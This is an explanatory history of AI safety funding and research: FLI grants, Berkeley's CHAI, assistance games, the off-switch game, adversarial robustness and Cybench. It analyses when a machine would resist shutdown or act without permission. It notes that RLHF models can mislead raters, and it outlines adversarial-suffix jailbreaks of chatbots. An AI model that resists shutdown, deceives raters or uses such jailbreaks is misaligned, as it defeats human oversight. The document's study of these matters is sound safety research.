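Evans used his award to study a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, an established technique in which an algorithm infers the goals that best explain a person's behaviour. The usual versions assume that people choose nearly as well as possible, apart from random mistakes. But people also procrastinate, give in to temptation and act on false beliefs. An algorithm that treats these lapses as considered choices will learn the wrong goals. The Future of Life Institute gave the example of people who value eight hours' sleep but regularly get less.

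In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built the errors people make into their three-part model of a person.

1. **Impatience.** A reward worth U that is d steps away feels worth U / (1 + kd) now, where k measures impatience. This formula, hyperbolic discounting, makes rewards lose value steeply over the first few steps and more slowly after that, so a person's ranking of two rewards can change as they approach the nearer one.

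2. **Beliefs and choice.** The person works out the expected value V(a) of each action a from what they believe, which may be false. They choose action a with probability proportional to exp(αV(a)). If α is large they nearly always take what seems best, and if α is zero they choose at random. Some people foresee their own changes of mind and plan around them, while others do not.

3. **Inference.** The algorithm starts with a probability for every combination of preferences, beliefs and biases. It multiplies each by the probability that such a person would have made the observed choices, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. It yields a joint estimate of what the person wants, what they believe and how they tend to go wrong.

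Here is a simplified version of one of their examples, with new numbers. A woman sets out for lunch. A doughnut shop is three blocks away. Another branch of the same chain is four blocks away in a different direction, on the way to a salad café, which is six blocks from where she starts. A doughnut is worth 4 to her and a salad 10, and k is 1.

At home, the salad feels worth 10/7, or about 1.4, while the nearer doughnut feels worth 4/4, or 1, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, the doughnut feels worth its full 4, but the salad, two blocks further on, feels worth only 10/3, or about 3.3, so she goes in and buys a doughnut.

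An algorithm that assumes she chose well will conclude that she likes doughnuts best. But that doesn't explain her route, because she could have bought the same doughnut one block closer to home. Suppose the algorithm initially gives an 80% chance that she is a doughnut lover who chooses sensibly and a 20% chance that she prefers salad but gives in to temptation. If a doughnut lover would take this route 5% of the time and a tempted salad lover 80% of the time, the chance that she prefers salad rises from 20% to (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 80%.

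Someone who foresaw the temptation might take a longer route to avoid the second shop. Even if that route put the café seven blocks away, the salad would feel worth 10/8, or 1.25, at the start, which is enough to justify the detour. The algorithm can treat such a detour as evidence that the person prefers salad but is prone to temptation. False beliefs can also explain a person's route. Someone who walks past a noodle shop may dislike noodles or may wrongly think the shop is closed.

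Evans and his colleagues also asked volunteers to interpret some of the same walks. Like the algorithm, the volunteers often attributed the walker's route to temptation or ignorance, and they seemed to allow for this when judging what the walker wanted.

The method can only find biases that a researcher has described in advance, and it worked in tiny simulated neighbourhoods with a handful of possible routes. A more basic problem is that any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and errors. The woman might love doughnuts and enjoy a longer walk. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a general preference for simple explanations cannot identify the right combination, because some absurd explanations, such as a person wanting the exact opposite of everything they do, are about as simple as the sensible one. An algorithm therefore needs assumptions about how people go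 wrong that it cannot get from their behaviour alone.

Developers of language models later relied mainly on people's ratings of a model's answers, rather than on models of this kind. The difficulty remained, because people who rate answers also have biases and can be misinformed. Evans moved on to studying language models. His website lists a 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely.

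### The 2018 round

FLI used Musk's money for a second, smaller competition, which made ten awards totalling $2 million. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists all ten, which ranged from $78,289 to $276,000. Open Philanthropy had given FLI $100,000 in 2017, mainly to organise a further call for proposals.

This round had the narrower purpose of funding research on the safety of general AI and on strategy for dealing with it. The average award was $200,000, compared with about $145,000 in 2015 excluding Bostrom's centre. Evans and Ermon won grants again. Allan Dafoe received $276,000 for the AI governance programme that became GovAI. José Hernández-Orallo, now a member of the EU's scientific panel on AI, received $220,000 to study types of general AI and their risks. Neither depended on FLI alone, since Open Philanthropy was already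 supporting Dafoe's programme and Leverhulme was supporting Cambridge's work on measuring AI.

The two rounds account for about $7.5 million of Musk's $10 million, once Open Philanthropy's share is taken out.

### Did the programme make AI safety respectable?

By April 2017, FLI had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the first round and 87 workshops that recipients had organised or attended. These numbers probably overstate how much new research the grants produced. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some applicants had relabelled their existing work as AI safety without changing it. Its programme officer, Daniel Dewey, who had not studied the projects in depth, thought four of the 37 were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself.

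FLI's larger claim is that it helped bring AI safety into the mainstream in 2015. There is some good evidence for this. Etopia News (2015), a personal blog, quoted a statement in which Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, welcomed the grants and urged other funders to join. Veloso had held the same post, and Selman and Francesca Rossi, another winner, held it later. All four received FLI money, so they had an interest in supporting its work. But they had secure careers, other funding, and little to gain from a subject their colleagues considered foolish.

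The programme may also have influenced public funders. An official at the US National Science Foundation, prompted partly by the open letter, contacted Russell, who argued for adding language similar to FLI's to a call for research proposals. Open Philanthropy wondered whether the publicity had encouraged DARPA's programme on explainable AI, but had no evidence of a link.

Other causes contributed at the same time. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had appeared six months before the conference, and Stephen Hawking and Musk had already made headlines with their warnings about AI. AI itself was improving quickly. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, years earlier than many experts had expected. Three months later, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which connected the subject to the machine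 learning that companies were using. Christiano and Steinhardt were among its six authors, but FLI's programme had little to do with the other four. The *Timeline of AI safety* also lists the Obama administration's work on AI among the reasons the subject became more mainstream in 2016.

The conference and letter seem to have mattered more than the grants. Thousands of researchers had signed the letter before FLI paid for any research. If the grants had made AI safety an ordinary academic career, the number of researchers in the field should have risen quickly once the first projects began, but Benjamin Todd estimated that there were still only about 100 in 2022. The field grew much faster after ChatGPT and its rivals showed the public what AI could do.

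Progress in AI was therefore probably the main reason the subject became respectable in universities. FLI's most likely contribution was to let senior computer scientists discuss it openly a year or two sooner than they otherwise would have. That made the conference a success, since it cost less than $150,000 and led directly to a gift about seventy times as large.

The grants are harder to judge. They supported influence functions and the preference work, and they helped several people who later became important in the field, but most of those people would have found other funding. The round was probably a modest success, and it could have achieved more if FLI had made fewer, larger awards and looked harder for deep learning researchers. Open Philanthropy took that approach when it began to fund established academics directly in 2017. It gave Liang and three graduate students $1.3 million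 over four years, five times as much as he had received from FLI.

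## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, funded from 2016

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years so that Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, could start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there. The grant was nearly as large as the total of about $7 million that FLI had divided among 37 teams. CHAI developed a mathematical theory of machines that are unsure what people want, though AI companies have made little use of it. The center also trained several dozen researchers, and several AI companies have hired people from this group.

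### Why Open Philanthropy backed Russell

Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries were using by 2020. Open Philanthropy thought Russell focused more on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority, and noted his good reputation throughout the field. Unlike MIRI's founders, he was a recognised expert and could supervise doctoral students in one of the world's leading computer science departments.

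Open Philanthropy was also studying how earlier donors had built new academic fields, and had the impression that they had very often paid for new university centres. It expected CHAI to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley joined Russell at the start, along with four other professors at Cornell and Michigan.

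Russell already had about $2.1 million for his own group: $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from his FLI award and $280,000 from DARPA. Leverhulme and FLI became CHAI's other founding funders. But Russell had plans for most of the $2.1 million, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without a large additional gift. It knew of nobody else likely to provide one soon. Russell's bid to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million was months from a decision and faced strong competition. Few early grants have such good evidence of counterfactual impact. Without this one, Russell would have continued his research, but there would probably have been no centre in 2016.

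Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that after two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. It has not published the result but continued to fund CHAI. In 2019 it added $200,000 for students and postdoctoral researchers. It also gave $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that hired machine learning researchers to work with CHAI. FHI had needed similar outside help with its administration.

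The largest grant was a five-year renewal in January 2021, which now stands at $11,955,246, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Open Philanthropy changed the amount in April 2024. The June 2022 funding totals in the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* imply that the renewal was originally about $11.4 million. These four grants total $18.4 million. By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CHAI nearly $780,000 by June 2022.

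### Assistance games

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. This works in chess, where the rules define winning, but it is dangerous when a powerful machine acts in the wider world, because nobody can write down everything people care about. Russell proposes three principles instead: the machine's only aim is to help people get what they want, it is uncertain what that is, and it treats their behaviour as evidence.

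Assistance games express these principles mathematically. Alan Fern and colleagues described a version in 2014. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Russell's doctoral students, developed another with Russell, Abbeel and Dragan in 2016, and they called it "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

1. **Two players.** A person and a machine act in the same world. At each step the world is in some state s, the person takes action a and the machine takes action b.

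2. **One shared reward.** Both players receive R(s, a, b; θ), where θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The machine has only a probability for each value θ might take.

3. **One aim.** Both try to maximise the expected sum of all rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

Because the machine's reward depends on θ, the machine benefits from learning θ. It may ask a question when the answer is worth the delay, or avoid an irreversible step until it knows more. In an assistance game, the person also has a reason to teach, and may choose an action partly because the machine can learn from it, as a cook might slow down to show an apprentice how to fold the dough. In Owain Evans's FLI project, by contrast, an algorithm watched people who were going about their business.

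### The off-switch game

Bostrom had argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch working.

In their game the machine moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

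Suppose a household robot is thinking of throwing away a pile of papers. This is worth +10 to the owner if the papers are rubbish and −20 if they are important. The robot puts the chance that they are rubbish at 0.6. Its options have these expected values:

- **Act at once:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- **Switch itself off:** 0.
- **Wait for an owner who knows what the papers are:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

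Waiting is best because the owner's veto removes the loss of 20 and keeps the gain of 10. In general, let U be the value of the action and π(U) the probability that the person allows it. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the expected value. For the papers, Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person always chooses correctly. It is greater than zero whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

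If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the papers are, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20), or 6 − 14e. With an error rate of 10%, waiting is still worth 4.6. With an error rate above about 43%, the value of waiting is negative, and the robot does better to switch itself off.

That outcome is harmless, but danger arises when the machine is more confident that its action is good, because then its best alternative to waiting is to act without permission. The table uses the same gain and loss but varies the machine's confidence.

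| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an owner who never errs | Error rate above which waiting is worse | Best alternative to waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switch itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% | Act at once |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Act at once |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% | Act at once |

A machine that is certain of what its owner wants gains nothing by waiting for even a perfect owner to decide, and it loses something if the owner ever makes a mistake. Sometimes the machine should ignore the person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. They model human error differently, assuming that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, but find the same trade-off between the machine's uncertainty and the person's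 reliability.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to tell which actions were worth proposing. A machine with faulty starting assumptions could also wrongly conclude that it knew exactly what people wanted, and then resist shutdown, as Russell concedes in *Progress Report* (2020). Ryan Carey had constructed examples in 2018 in which a programmer's error had this effect.

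Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, applies even to a machine with no such error. After enough observation, the machine may have nothing more to learn from a person's reactions. It may still be uncertain what the person wants, but asking would no longer help, so it would act on its best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the machine might also disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself if it can learn about the person's wishes in other ways. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that a machine with private information may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational.

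The off-switch game identifies a condition under which a machine would accept human control, but does not explain how to build a machine that meets the condition and keeps meeting it as it learns. It did give researchers a precise way to argue about the question.

### What happened when language models arrived

Developers of language models chose a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the model further to give answers that this program scores highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and other companies followed.

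Assistance games were much harder to use. The machine has to plan while considering every goal the person might have, which is impossible to compute exactly in any complicated setting. Developers also need a realistic model of how a person will respond to the machine's actions. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers had largely dismissed the approach for complex tasks. Earlier experiments had mostly used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals.

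By 2020, CHAI's researchers had argued that many ways of learning from human feedback were special cases of their theory. The theory helps explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes wrong. RLHF rewards answers that people rate highly, so a model can do well by misleading the raters and has little reason to ask what a user means. But companies built popular products without the theory and dealt with many of these faults by changing the training data and the instructions to raters.

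### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley team that included Russell and Dragan, made the main attempt to show that assistance games could work at a larger scale. Open Philanthropy's funding for CHAI helped pay for the work. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from blocks and an AI assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. The building space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain one point when either correctly places or removes a block, and lose one when either does so incorrectly.

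The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Since most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, it learned to build almost nothing. Even after several adjustments, it contributed only about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It separates predicting the person's plan from choosing the assistant's actions. A neural network uses what has happened so far to predict the finished house and the person's next move. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of actions, using those predictions to estimate which would help most.

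To train the assistant, the team needed a simulated person. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, a skilled human helped them. A program that only imitated these people predicted their moves well but built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated. Programs that only pursued the goal built faster than people do and didn't behave like them. The best simulation combined imitation with planning.

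With that simulated person, the results were as follows.

| Assistant | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

The team then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. Participants rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 on a five-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it made the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

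This is good evidence that assistance games are not limited to toy problems. It does not show that they are better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero only with imitation, the stage before RLHF in training a language model. They thought RLHF would be hard to apply in the game, since a rater can't easily judge whether a single step to the left was useful. They also measured helpfulness but did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

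The paper suggests how to apply the method to language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. A coding assistant could face hidden tests, so it would gain nothing by hiding a bug from the user. No leading AI company is known to train its main models with assistance games.

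Russell still thinks the underlying idea is right. In October 2026 he commented on OpenAI's decision to cancel a model after tests found it misaligned. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regretted using the term "alignment" because it suggests people must build machines that know exactly what humans want. He considers that impossible and wants governments to certify AI models before release, as they do aircraft.

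### Beating superhuman Go programs

CHAI also did research that had little to do with assistance games. In 2020 Adam Gleave, another of Russell's students, and several colleagues showed that a simulated robot could beat a well-trained opponent by making strange movements that caused the opponent to fail. Gleave, Tony Wang and nine others, including Russell, then applied the idea to KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human.

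Researchers trained an attacking program by having it repeatedly play the Go program KataGo. The attacker never became good at Go. It won by letting KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounding KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer during play.

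The result, published in 2023, is useful for AI safety because it shows that a system can perform better than any person on average and still fail badly when somebody looks for its weak points. KataGo had shown no sign of the weakness in millions of ordinary games. In 2024 some of the same researchers tried three defences against such attacks, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. CHAI shares the credit with FAR.AI, a safety research group that Gleave co-founded in 2022.

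### *Human Compatible* and its audience

Russell explained his theory to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). The Financial Times and the Guardian named it a book of the year, and the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Judea Pearl said it had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns. Pearl had no obvious reason to change his mind in public, though publishers do choose endorsements to sell books. In 2020 Russell added the risks of fixed objectives and the basic theory of assistance games to his textbook, so students now learn about the subject in ordinary AI courses.

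Russell's influence on law is less clear. In *Progress Report* (2023), Russell and his staff call his role "instrumental" in getting recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, into the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The European Parliament's 2023 draft put the largest platforms' systems in that category, but the final law did not.

### Where the researchers went

By 2020 CHAI had about 25 doctoral students. Its alumni include the people below. Information about their later posts comes mainly from CHAI's *Our People* page as of September 2026, where some entries are old.

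| Name | Role at Berkeley | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | Doctoral student, 2014–2020 | Google DeepMind, safety of general AI |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student, 2013–2020 | Professor at MIT |
| Jaime Fisac | Doctoral student, 2013–2018 | Professor at Princeton; safe robots |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Doctoral student, 2012–2017 | Professor at Stanford; robots that learn from people |
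| Adam Gleave | Doctoral student, 2017–2023 | Co-founder of FAR.AI |
| Dan Hendrycks | Doctoral student, 2018–2022 | Director of the Center for AI Safety |
| Sam Toyer | Doctoral student, 2018–2024 | OpenAI, model safety |
| Lawrence Chan | Doctoral student | METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities |
| Daniel Filan | Doctoral student | MATS, a training programme for safety researchers |
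| Alex Turner | Research fellow, 2022–2023 | Google DeepMind, alignment |
| Michael Dennis | Doctoral student, 2016–2023 | Google DeepMind |
| Smitha Milli | Doctoral student, 2017–2022 | Meta, effects of recommender systems |

While still a student, Shah started the weekly Alignment Newsletter, which by 2020 had more than 1,700 subscribers and had summarised almost 1,500 papers. Hadfield-Menell may have been the first person to get a job at a major university with a talk about misaligned AI, as far as CHAI's staff knew.

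CHAI also held an annual workshop, which grew from 30 people in 2017 to more than 200 in 2023. Just over half of the 2020 attendees said it had led them to change their work significantly, though people may overstate a workshop's effect when they have just enjoyed it.

CHAI was still operating in 2026, but there is little public information about its recent work. The latest progress report on its website is from May 2023, and its list of people still says one professor will move to Princeton in July 2018. Dragan went to Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead work on AI safety. The 2021 grant renewal was due to end around the start of 2026.

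### Were the people the real return?

Judged only by the theory they funded, the grants look disappointing so far, so the case for CHAI rests mainly on its people. About nine of the 22 alumni listed on its website work directly on AI safety, and several of them lead teams or organisations.

But these were very able students at a famous university, and most would have found good supervisors without CHAI. Sadigh, Hadfield-Menell, Fisac and Shah had all started their doctorates before the 2016 grant. Hadfield-Menell was already working with Russell, and the first paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning appeared before CHAI opened. Hendrycks's two main supervisors, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, were not among CHAI's founding professors.

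Students who find another supervisor usually change subject too, which weakens the objection. In 2016 very few professors anywhere would supervise a thesis on alignment. Shah began his doctorate in programming languages and became convinced that AI safety was important before joining CHAI in his fourth year. Without CHAI, he might have had to leave Berkeley or finish a thesis on something else. CHAI also gave later students more reason to come to Berkeley. By 2020 more applicants were mentioning the centre by name, and a record six new doctoral students joined it that autumn.

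As a rough estimate, suppose 50 students and researchers have passed through CHAI and 20 of them work on AI safety, about the same share as among the alumni on its website. If half of the 20 would be doing so anyway, CHAI added ten people to the field at about $1.8 million each. If three-quarters would be, it added five at about $3.7 million each. That is nearly twice the comparable estimate for FHI, but in both cases the money also paid for research, and neither figure measures how good the people were.

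The launch grant was probably a hit. It created a centre that would not otherwise have existed, at a time when students had few alternatives, and helped train people who now run important parts of the field. The renewal cost twice as much and probably changed less, because by 2021 Hadfield-Menell was about to start supervising students at MIT and Open Philanthropy was funding other Berkeley professors directly. The renewal's best chance of being a hit is for developers to adopt something like AssistanceZero, but none is known to have done so.

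## Grants to established machine learning researchers, 2017 to 2021

FLI's 2015 competition had attracted few deep learning researchers, so from 2017 Open Philanthropy approached leading academics directly and offered to fund safety research in their own laboratories. It hoped to solve technical problems, train younger researchers and make safety a normal part of machine learning. The grants paid for some good research, mostly on systems far simpler than today's language models, and several recipients later took senior safety jobs. Yoshua Bengio, the most famous recipient, became a leading campaigner for AI safety, but only six years after his grant and apparently for reasons unrelated to it.

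### The terms of the grants

Open Philanthropy's grant to Percy Liang became the model for later ones. According to its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, he would spend about 20% of his research time on the work and employ three graduate students. He planned to choose among four topics: making systems resist deliberate attacks, verifying that a system does what its designers intended, building systems that can detect their own uncertainty, and specifying a system's goals in ordinary language. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which topics mattered most, but left the choice to him. Daniel Dewey, who handled the grant, had doubted one line of research until Liang persuaded him that it was useful.

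Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan received similar terms at Berkeley. They each promised about 20% of their time, with help from four students, and planned to study how misspecified objectives make robots misbehave, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*. In 2021 Open Philanthropy made several narrower grants for work on adversarial robustness, a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. Dawn Song at Berkeley and the four professors in the table were among the recipients.

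| Year | Recipient | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford | $1.34 million | Four years |
| 2017 | Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, Montreal | $2.4 million | Four years |
| 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1.45 million | Four years |
| 2018–2021 | 30 doctoral students | About $6.9 million | Up to five years each |
| 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | $1.11 million | Three years |
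| 2021 | Aleksander Madry, MIT | $1.43 million | Three years |
| 2021 | Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Three years |
| 2021 | David Wagner, Berkeley | $330,000 | Three years |
| 2021 | Matthias Hein, Tübingen | $300,000 | Three years |
| 2021 | Three early-career robustness researchers | $1.65 million | Three years |
| 2021 | Percy Liang, renewal | $1.5 million | Three years |

These grants add up to about $18.7 million, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy gave CHAI.

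### A proof that no attack can succeed

In 2013 researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Others trained networks to resist the known attacks, but attackers then found stronger ones. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang tried to end this cycle with a proof that covers every attack of a given size, including unknown ones.

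Their network reads handwritten digits. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and an attacker who knows everything about the network may change every pixel by up to 0.1. For an image of a 3, the margin f is the network's score for a wrong answer, such as 8, minus its score for 3. The attacker succeeds by raising f above zero, and the proof sets an upper limit on how high f can go.

1. **Start with a simpler classifier.** Suppose f is just a weighted sum of the pixels. The best attack moves each pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction raises f. With three pixels whose weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, this adds 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. A picture that starts with f = −0.5 ends at −0.15, so the classifier still reads it correctly. One that starts at −0.2 ends at 0.15, and the attack succeeds.

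2. **Allow for a network's changing weights.** In a neural network, the effect of each pixel on f depends on the rest of the picture. Measuring these effects only at the original picture is unsafe, because a network can be insensitive there and very sensitive a short distance away. The proof therefore uses the greatest total sensitivity anywhere within the attacker's reach:

   f(attacked picture) ≤ f(original picture) + 0.1 × (greatest total sensitivity).

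3. **Give the attacker extra power.** The network has 500 hidden units, each of which works roughly like a switch that passes a signal on or blocks it. The proof supposes that the attacker can set all 500 switches freely, even in combinations that no real picture could produce. This can overstate the danger but never understate it.

4. **Make the sum solvable.** There are 2^500 combinations of switches, far too many to check. The last step replaces each on-or-off choice with an arrow that can point in any direction. The imaginary attacker gains still more freedom, but the problem becomes a semidefinite programme, a type that computers can solve efficiently.

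If f is still below zero for every wrong digit after these overestimates, no attack of the permitted size can change the network's answer for that picture.

For ordinary networks, the overestimates were so large that the proof was useless. Raghunathan and her colleagues solved this by making the ceiling part of the training, so that the network learned to be easy to certify as well as accurate. The trained network misread 4.2% of 10,000 unaltered test pictures. They proved that no permitted attack could raise this above 35%. The strongest attack they tried raised it to about 16%, so the true worst case was between about 16% and 35%.

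Training for the guarantee sacrificed some accuracy. A network of the same size that they trained against a known attack made only 11% errors under that attack, but nobody could prove that a better attack did not exist. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had meanwhile developed a different proof, which limited the error rate to 26% for a network of the same size and 5.7% for a deeper one. Each method gave limits above 90% on networks trained for the other, too high to be much use. A second paper that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), extended the first method to deeper networks and obtained meaningful guarantees for three that had not been trained for it.

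### From altered pictures to chatbots

Certified defences have little direct bearing on the safety of today's language models. A proof needs an exact description of what the attacker may do and what counts as a mistake. In digit recognition, the attacker can change pixels only within a set limit, and a mistake is a wrong digit. Someone trying to get weapon instructions from a chatbot can write anything, and whether the reply is dangerous is partly a matter of judgement. Language models are also vastly larger than a network with 500 hidden units.

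The more useful legacy is the habit of looking for the worst case. In 2023 Kolter, Andy Zou and several colleagues adapted attacks on image classifiers to chatbots. Their program searched for strings of apparently meaningless characters that, when added to a harmful request, made a model more likely to comply. They developed the strings on models whose inner workings were public, but some also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial systems. Like the Go program KataGo, these models performed well on average but had a weakness that ordinary tests missed.

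Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee, which can delay model releases. Madry went to OpenAI in 2023 to lead its work on catastrophic risks, but the company moved him to reasoning research the next year. Dragan took charge of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Three of the few professors who received grants obtained such posts, but the grants probably had little to do with it. Kolter was working on robustness years before Open Philanthropy gave him $330,000, and Dragan had helped to start CHAI before receiving her grant with Levine. Levine later co-founded a company that builds general-purpose AI for robots.

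### Liang's test of hacking ability

Liang moved further from his earlier work and began to build tests that compare language models. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which he released with 26 colleagues, measures how well the models can hack. It uses 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a secret string. In one task, the program's files reveal a username and password, but the login page also requires a one-time code. The model has to notice that a careless comparison in the program accepts the value "true" in place of the code.

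The test rates each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. This gives officials a more meaningful scale than a percentage. The test also splits tasks into smaller steps, so a model that finds the flaw but cannot exploit it gets partial credit. In 2024, without those steps to guide them, the best models could solve only tasks that the fastest team had solved in 11 minutes or less.

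Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls the hacking test Cybench a "key fixture" in the testing that developers and governments do before a model's release. Coefficient Giving funded Cybench, so it has reason to praise it, but others have adopted the test. The US AI Safety Institute used it on OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, and Anthropic has published its models' scores. By 2026 the strongest models could solve nearly all the tasks. A perfect score now shows that a model is good at hacking, but testers need harder problems to measure how good.

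Cybench is the clearest practical benefit of Open Philanthropy's support for Liang, but only a little of the credit belongs to the 2017 grant. Stanford later received a separate $2.9 million for a cybersecurity benchmark, more than twice the original award. The 2017 grant contributed by keeping Liang in regular contact with people who worried about dangerous AI, with discussions of his results planned every six months.

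### The doctoral fellows

The fellowships supported people earlier in their careers. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* reports that Dewey's programme promised seven students about $1.25 million over five years and gave them broad freedom to decide which research would be most valuable. By 2021 the number of applicants had risen from about 180 to 397, according to Open Philanthropy.

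| Fellow | Class | Research at the time of the award | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Provably reliable systems | Professor at Carnegie Mellon; robustness |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | AI that plays poker | OpenAI; models that reason at length |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Building much larger neural networks | Co-founder and head of Cohere, which sells language models |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2020 | Reliability in unfamiliar situations; human values | Director of the Center for AI Safety |
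| Ethan Perez | 2020 | AI that answers questions people cannot | Anthropic; safety research |
| Alex Tamkin | 2020 | Understanding and guiding general-purpose systems | Anthropic; how people use and misuse AI |
| Peter Henderson | 2020 | Reliable decisions; AI in law | Professor at Princeton; AI, law and policy |
| Collin Burns | 2021 | Using language to control and interpret AI | OpenAI; supervising models more capable than their supervisors |
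| Jesse Mu | 2021 | Using language to make AI easier to interpret | Anthropic; safety research |

At least six of the 30 fellows went on to work mainly on safety. If half of those six would have done so anyway, the programme added three people for $6.9 million, or about $2.3 million each. That is within the range estimated for CHAI, though both estimates include Hendrycks.

The fellowship offered $40,000 a year plus tuition, but the money alone probably changed few careers, because students this good can usually find funding for a doctorate. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) invited applications from people who already had funding but liked the programme's mission and community. Open Philanthropy also planned gatherings where fellows could meet each other and researchers with similar concerns. Those contacts may have helped more than the stipend if a student's supervisor had no interest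 in AI risk.

### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Bengio is one of the founders of deep learning and shared the 2018 Turing Award. The main reason to fund him was his students. According to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017), many of the most talented people in machine learning spent time in his lab before moving on, so interest in safety might spread from there to the rest of the field.

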